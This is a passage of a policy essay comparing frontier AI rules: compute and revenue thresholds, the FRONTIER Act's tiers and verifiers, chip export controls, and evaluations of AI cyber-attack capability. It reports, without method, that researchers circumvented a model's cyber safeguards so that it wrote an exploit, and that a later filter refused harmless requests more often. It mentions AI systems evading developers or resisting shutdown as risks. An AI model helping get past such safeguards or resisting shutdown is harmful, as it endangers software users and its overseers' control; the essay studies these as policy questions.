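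One alternative is to regulate the users of AI, most of whom are smaller actors. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against this by citing HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media. Their example is a small business, although they also say the bill exempted small businesses that used AI. Their point still applies to larger employers. Few users can examine how a model works, and users far outnumber frontier developers.

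### Three size tests

The tests now in law or under discussion all begin with a model above 10^26 operations and then add a condition about money.

California and Illinois test whether a company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have used the same figure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

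The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Size test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each new model when deploying it; report critical safety incidents |
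| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk plan, pay for a yearly independent audit, register, and report catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed verifier with continuing access |

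The sums cover three years, so the middle tier requires annual revenue of only about $17 million and annual spending of about $330 million. The bill's definition of AI development spending includes training, security and evaluation, but does not mention the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic has published a policy framework and a draft bill of its own. Its size test is either AI revenue of $500 million or research spending of $1 billion a year.

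### Five developers

The table shows how these tests give different results for five invented companies. The first four have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The fifth, an insurer, has downloaded such a model and fine-tuned it on its claims records. Figures in brackets are totals over 36 months, and the last three columns show whether each company meets both the size test and the model condition.

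| Developer | Revenue last year | AI development spending last year | California, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $20 billion ($32 billion) | $12 billion ($20 billion) | Yes | Yes, very large | Yes |
| Funded laboratory without revenue | None | $2 billion ($3 billion) | No | No | Yes |
| Trailing open-weight company | $200 million ($350 million) | $400 million ($1.1 billion) | No | Yes, large | No |
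| Foreign developer with a rich owner | $20 million; whole group $80 billion ($230 billion) | $1.2 billion; whole group ($4 billion) | Yes | Yes, large | Yes |
| Insurer that fine-tunes | $10 billion ($29 billion) | $5 million ($10 million) | No | No | No |

Every test covers the incumbent, so the choice between them matters mainly for everyone else.

The laboratory without revenue is the most troubling case. It spends $2 billion a year, more than enough for a frontier training run, but California and Illinois use only a revenue test, and the FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending. Under these rules it would still be an ordinary frontier developer and would have to report on models when it releases them, but it may never release one if it has nothing to sell. If it used its model only internally, perhaps to develop a better one, the FRONTIER Act would require it to report critical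 safety incidents and very little else. This is a serious omission if the danger is loss of control, because a developer can lose control of a system before it has any customers.

Anthropic's draft closes the gap by using "or". Congress could not simply put the same word into the FRONTIER Act, because $50 million of revenue over three years would then be enough by itself to put almost any frontier developer with a modest product in the middle tier. An "and" test can use a low revenue figure because the spending condition already excludes most companies, but an "or" test needs high figures for both revenue and spending. A spending test alone, like the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, would give the same five results as Anthropic's draft.

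By contrast, only the FRONTIER Act places the trailing open-weight company in a heavier tier. Its $1.1 billion of spending over three years is too little to meet Anthropic's annual spending test, and its revenue is too low to meet California's revenue test. A real company of this kind might fail the model condition before its size mattered, as the developers of DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 would if those were their largest models.

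The result for the foreign developer depends on its owner. The developer earns $20 million a year by itself, but California's law and the FRONTIER Act add the revenue of affiliated companies. The federal bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another company "through an intermediary". Lawyers usually write "directly or through an intermediary". Read literally, the July text might leave out a parent that owns the developer directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake. Collecting a fine from a company with no American offices would be a separate problem.

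Without the model condition, California would regulate the insurer as a frontier developer because of its revenue alone. The FRONTIER Act is less clear than the state laws about whether a company that lightly fine-tunes a very large model has "trained" a frontier model. Even if the insurer counted as having trained one, its $10 million of spending would keep it out of the heavier tiers.

Under the federal bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. Raising them would keep the rules from spreading to ordinary companies as computing becomes cheaper. But if a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

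### From reports to licences

A reporting rule lets a company release its model as long as it tells the authorities what it has done. Under a licensing rule, the company must submit the model and its test results and wait for permission to release it. The difference is greatest when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with new AI systems, because the company can then release the model under a reporting rule but not under a licensing rule.

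Licensing briefly had prominent supporters. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. Asked how to set the level, he said compute would be the easiest measure but capabilities would be more accurate. Two months later Markus Anderljung and co-authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement. Licences to develop or deploy frontier models were among the strictest means they considered. They also warned that the regulated companies could gain influence over this kind of regulation.

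California's legislature passed a milder bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose failure to do so caused such harm. Developers, rather than an agency, would have judged whether their models were safe enough to release.

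Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His objection is a sound warning about misuse, but it is at least as good a reason to add rules for dangerous small models as to have none for large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but relies mainly on disclosure.

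At the federal level, the Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order on AI security in June 2026 set up a scheme that developers may join or ignore. Whatever criteria officials use, each developer decides whether its models are covered, so the order is not a licensing system. When the government suspended Anthropic models that same month, it relied on export controls.

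In September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that this accord is also voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". These arrangements focus on the frontier even more narrowly than the state laws do, because they place no obligations on a laboratory that was not invited or that declined.

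### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors rather than developers. A company in the top tier would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to check whether the company manages catastrophic risks adequately. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes continuing access to unredacted material rather than a single test before release.

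Under these checks, a company's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This standard would be hard to apply because, while a verifier might have a reasonable idea of how much a company's customers gain from a model, nobody has good statistics on engineered pandemics or on systems that evade their developers.

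Verifiers would also have mixed incentives. Because the developer hires the verifier, the verifier may be reluctant to report problems that could lose it a client. But the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and it requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it reported the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and was ignored, which gives it a fairly strong incentive to report problems in writing.

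If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and could be renewed only with new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

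The bill lets a company release its model unless the government can show why it should not, whereas a licence would require the company to justify the release. This protects developers from a slow or overcautious agency, but it requires the government to recognise a danger in time.

Emergency orders could apply to any frontier developer, including the laboratory without revenue in the table, but only companies in the top tier would have a verifier. The Secretary would probably learn about trouble at the laboratory from its own incident report, a whistleblower or the news. Even a prompt order might come too late for an open-weight model, because other people may already have copies. The bill partly addresses this by treating the publication of an existing model's weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new report at or before publication.

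Other proposals would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of AI superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress had created a federal safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as break into secured computers or keep running when someone tries to shut it down, so in principle it could cover a small developer's model. The authorities would still have to find the model, and a developer might choose not to run the tests that would reveal such abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite this second problem as a reason not to base regulation on dangerous capabilities.

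### The bills in early December 2026

Neither chamber of Congress had passed a frontier safety bill by 4 December. The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. A comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, lists transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verifiers among the draft's provisions. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven of these passed the House Science Committee, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

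The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. They will take control in January. Trahan began to rewrite the bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The new duties might partly close the gap for a laboratory that only uses its models internally, depending on which tiers they apply to.

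The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the rewrite would let more protective state laws stand, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, but she had not yet published the full text. A state could then apply stricter rules to the laboratory without revenue or use a lower compute threshold than Congress, both of which the July version would probably have prevented.

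Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) report in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* that the year's incidents had increased the pressure on them, and that Thune said in September that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me". Reuters reported on 11 September that the negotiators were discussing a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to design models to prevent catastrophic risks. They also aimed to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

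A power to block releases would work like a licence if developers had to wait for the government's decision, and more like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders if they could release a model unless the government intervened. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. By the end of September the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In late November he expressed hope for agreement in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

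Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Any federal law will therefore need Trump's consent or a good deal of Republican support.

### Whether such rules protect incumbents

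Many economists and start-up founders distrust regulation that large companies support. Some compliance costs are the same regardless of a company's size, so they take a larger share of a small company's budget. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and lobbyists who influence the details of a rule. When the head of OpenAI asks Congress to require licences, or Anthropic drafts a bill, it is reasonable to wonder whether they want safety or fewer competitors.

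One reply is that the rules exempt new entrants. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under any of the three size tests, and neither does a university group that trains its own small model. A company reaches the lowest tier only if it begins or completes a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, and writing a report on the model would add little to that cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise argue that a high spending threshold would spare small firms and reduce the pressure towards market concentration.

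This reply succeeds for most smaller actors, but it is less convincing for companies just above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the middle tier's plan and yearly audit cost $5 million. The trailing open-weight company in the table would pay 1.25 percent of its annual AI development spending, and the incumbent about 0.04 percent. The trailing company could probably afford this, but its burden would be about 30 times heavier relative to its spending. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, have a similar effect. At the maximum rate, fines for a single violation would equal the trailing company's yearly revenue after 200 days, and the incumbent's after about 55 years.

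Licensing would create a larger disadvantage, because it takes time as well as money. While an agency examines a new model, an incumbent can keep selling last year's, but a company with no earlier product has nothing to sell, and a three-month delay could use up much of a short technical lead. Exempting small companies doesn't help a challenger whose model is good enough to compete at the frontier, because a licensing agency would want to examine that model. The objection is therefore much stronger against licensing than against the reporting duties that states have enacted. Emergency orders would harm challengers less, because they would delay only models that the government has specific reason to fear.

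Large companies' support for a rule is weak evidence for or against it, because a rule can be both good for the public and convenient for an incumbent. Anthropic's size test would cover Anthropic. Since a company has to meet only one of its criteria, it would also cover well-funded rivals that have little revenue. Covering those rivals may be self-interested, but it would also close the gap in the other tests. Representative Sam Liccardo, whom Saxena quotes, says that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits.

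Figures on actual compliance costs would help settle the matter, but there is little public evidence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which the association counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it doesn't show what an audit would cost a company with a model trained with 10^26 operations.

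Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the association's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. He gives the example of online age checks, and he may well be right about those, since many small services have to comply with such laws. But the frontier laws exempt small businesses, and the three states use much the same wording, so a developer can reuse most of its work from one state in the next. Better evidence could come from California, whose law has applied since January 2026. If compliance is a serious burden, it should show most clearly when frontier developers whose revenue has just passed $500 million are compared with those still slightly below that amount.

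## Export controls on chips and models

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply to companies that already have the chips for a frontier training run. Export controls restrict sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, so a government can use them to decide which foreign companies get the chips in the first place. The American controls depend on where the buyer is based, which chips it wants and how many, and hardly at all on how carefully it tests its models. A laboratory in Beijing needs a licence for a chip that one in Texas can order without a licence, even if the Beijing laboratory is more careful.

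The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules. It also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including nearly all advanced chips.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

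TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The formula includes bit length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. In the official technical note, which Gomsa (2026) reproduces, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

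Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

In a real training run, a chip might sustain 40 percent of this.

In October 2022, the United States began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best products but had slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is TPP relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of roughly 2,370, just under the 2,400 limit for chips of its density. Chip thresholds, like compute thresholds, encourage companies to stay just below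 them.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips sent to China |
| October 2023 | Density test; licences for about 40 countries, and for companies based in China wherever they operate |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; stricter customer checks by chip factories |
| April to July 2025 | Halt on H20 sales to China, then a reversal |
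| May 2025 | Commerce announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for five more countries |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, was the clearest attempt to rank the world's developers. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. All other countries, such as India, Switzerland and Poland, faced national caps on chip purchases.

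The cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. If one company had received a country's entire allowance and each chip had sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, it could have finished a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. A run ten times larger would have taken more than a year and a half. So the cap would have let a middle-group country reach the American states' threshold, but the country would have had trouble keeping up with the leaders after that. Data centres that met security standards could apply for larger allowances.

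Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

Sellers had to notify the government before shipping chips totaling 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s), according to a summary on JD Supra. The exemption spared universities, hospitals and most start-ups the paperwork. It also shows how little the drafters expected to control smaller actors, because the 1,700 H100s it allowed could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about two months.

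The rule would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, but not to publish them openly. No known open-weight model was that large in January 2025, so the exception had little effect then, but it would have become a large loophole as open-weight developers caught up.

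According to the same law firm, the government wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted its security conditions. A worldwide system also made it harder to route chips to China through a third country. These security conditions are the closest American chip controls have come to rewarding careful conduct, but they concerned theft and resale, so a company could meet them without testing any models for dangerous capabilities.

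Chip companies protested, as did partner governments that disliked being in the second group. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). The administration had a point that national caps were crude, since a Swiss university and an unknown reseller in Switzerland would have drawn on the same allowance for large orders. But the government had no replacement ready and took eighteen months to write one.

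### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented access to them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. Most lawyers thought this was legal, because the customer never received a chip.

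The replacement rule closes much of this remote-access route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several that share their workload. This is about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

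The supplier must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, the agency presumes that the supplier knew it needed a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Companies can still rent any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

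The threshold seems well suited to limiting large training runs. A Chinese company could presumably rent 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres, but it could not easily combine the chips to train one large model. It could still use them to train five smaller models or to run models for customers.

Suppliers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the seller files reports. These additions bring the list to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The list also includes the United Arab Emirates, but most applications for it carry a presumption of approval. The new system has no general national caps and looks less like a ranking of countries than the old one did, but most cases still depend on the buyer's nationality.

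The legal basis for controlling rented computing is in dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The agency had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now says its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting. If a court disagreed, the bill would matter a great deal, but Congress would have to start again on it in January. Among other proposals from 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check a chip's location, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales.

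### The H200 and two governments' permits

The Trump administration relaxed the rules for some chip purchases while tightening them for rented chips. Before 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security by default refused applications to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips below certain limits. The law firm Pillsbury gives these as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the first, with a TPP of around 36,000.

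Sellers may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as they ship to American customers, and the sales must not reduce American supply. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The government also collects a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

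The conditions on buyers work only as well as they are checked. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* summarises a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose listed address showed no sign of activity and whose owners had ties to a restricted investment firm. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

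China also restricts H200 imports, admitting the chips only under case-by-case permits, and it wants its technology companies to buy domestic processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

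In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", but by November they no longer were. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October for the chip family that includes the H200, then said it had stopped shipping these products, without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or perhaps the count is too high.

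If the count is right, the Chinese government is now withholding about as much computing power from its own companies as Epoch AI attributes to all of SpaceXAI at the end of 2025.

### The order against Anthropic

Export controls normally keep a technology from actors who do not yet have it. In June 2026 the US government used them against an actor that already had the technology. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

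On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all users worldwide.

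The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests concern one method rather than everything Fable 5 can do. But if the results are accurate, the order stopped the most closely watched developer from providing a capability that was still available from a trailing Chinese company's model.

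Commerce approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review essay examines the published letter and identifies two legal bases for it. 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 regulates exports for military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The military intelligence regulation fits badly because the order covered all foreign nationals, not only users in those countries.

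It is also unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who queries Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights. The essay compares this to cloud computing, which the agency had treated as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because foreign laboratories can distil the model. This is a serious concern, but the essay notes that the rules do not treat ordinary program code as a controlled release merely because an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source from it. The rescinded control on model weights would not clearly have helped the government's case, because it concerned the weights themselves.

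In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce for its evidence and legal reasoning. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability as the restricted models. A company that used the restricted models sued on 23 June.

Kessler later testified that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that developers now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government, so the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first.

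The letter's one advantage over a domestic licensing law was speed. It took effect within hours and did not depend on a compute or revenue threshold. But the company had no published standard to meet and got no hearing, and the government could not take comparable action against an open-weight model.

### Effects on Chinese laboratories

There is little good evidence on the effects of the chip controls, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. But Chinese companies have behaved as if chips were scarce. They rented computing power abroad on a large scale, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

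Smuggling is further evidence of scarcity, and it also shows how much the controls leak. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range suggests that little is known about the true number. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes a single alleged scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers. At an assumed server price of $40,000 per chip, that would be more than 60,000 chips.

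A leak of 140,000 chips is enough to supply several serious laboratories, but it provides less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips are also harder to use in one large cluster because they arrive in batches and their owners cannot openly ask the manufacturer for support. Export controls can therefore fail to stop many chips and still keep the largest training runs out of reach.

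Critics of the controls point to the quality of Chinese models. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026. DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence against the current controls than it seems, because Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the original rule and could sell it legally in China until October 2023. Kimi K3 is stronger evidence because it came out nearly four years after the first controls.

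The release of Moonshot AI's model does not prove that the export controls had no effect. With more chips, the company might have trained a better model, and other Chinese companies might have trained comparable ones. The chip shortage may also have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they then published. Chip controls also do not stop a laboratory from distilling American models.

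Another possible drawback is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor, as Nvidia has argued for years. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. But the Chinese government has continued to restrict the H200 even after the United States allowed its sale, evidently to protect its own chipmakers. Nvidia would therefore not necessarily have kept its position if the United States had allowed free sales of the H200.

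The controls have probably reduced the number and size of Chinese frontier training runs. They have done much less to limit the spread of capable models, because a single laboratory with enough chips can supply everyone else by publishing its models' weights.

### Large clusters and small ones

The difference comes from the numbers of chips involved. The table uses the same sustained speed as before, 4 × 10^14 operations per second per H100 or H200, for chips assumed to work together without interruption.

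| Number of chips | Example | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One server | 33 years | 99 years | 990 years |
| 750 | November 2026 threshold for rented computing | 4 months | 13 months | 11 years |
| 1,700 | Yearly small-order exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule | 8 weeks | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10,000 | H200s that several Chinese internet companies each obtained | 10 days | 4 weeks | 10 months |
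| 100,000 | Reported American allowance for ByteDance or Tencent | 1 day | 3 days | 4 weeks |

A government that wants to keep a foreign company from training with 10^26 operations has to prevent it from assembling tens of thousands of chips. This is difficult but feasible, because very few companies design or manufacture such chips and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. The authorities can lose track of a thousand chips here and there and still prevent the training run. The table also shows how much the outcome depends on the licences the government grants. A single allowance of 100,000 H200s would be enough to complete a frontier training run in a month if the buyer could use them all in one place.

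Someone who wants to misuse an existing model needs far fewer chips than someone training a frontier model. Fine-tuning an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, or an hour and a half on eight chips, and running the finished model takes even less hardware. As Toner noted, export controls cannot stop anyone from collecting eight GPUs. They also do not apply to a criminal in the United States who buys a server from an American shop.

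Better methods also reduce the compute a capability requires, moving it to the left in the table. If a capability that first required 10^26 operations later requires 10^25, a company with 1,700 chips needs six months instead of five years. Chip controls therefore work best for a frontier target, as long as the government keeps comparing the exports it allows with the largest current training runs. For a fixed-capability target, they can delay access to the capability. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the required compute falls and whether anyone with enough chips publishes the weights first.

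## The argument for concentrating on frontier training runs

Export controls and compute thresholds both work best on very large training runs. That makes the frontier a convenient place to regulate, but convenience is a poor reason if most of the harm comes from elsewhere. The fuller argument for concentrating on the frontier has five premises:

1. New dangerous capabilities appear first in the most capable models.
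2. The developers of these models are few, visible and able to bear the cost of rules.
3. Loss of control is most likely where companies train the most capable systems and use them internally.
4. Concentrated power is a danger that only existing holders of the technology pose.
5. What authorities learn at the frontier warns everyone else of what will spread.

A person can reject some of these and still accept the conclusion. Someone who finds loss of control far-fetched, for example, may still want the authorities to find out how much frontier models help with cyberattacks.

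### Where dangerous capabilities appear first

The best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections, called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and must carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The testers usually give each model ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

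*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models got further with more computing power, but none finished a scenario. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to do so in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two finished attempts, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three and also covers a later version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026).

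| Model | Released | Attempts finished | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | – |
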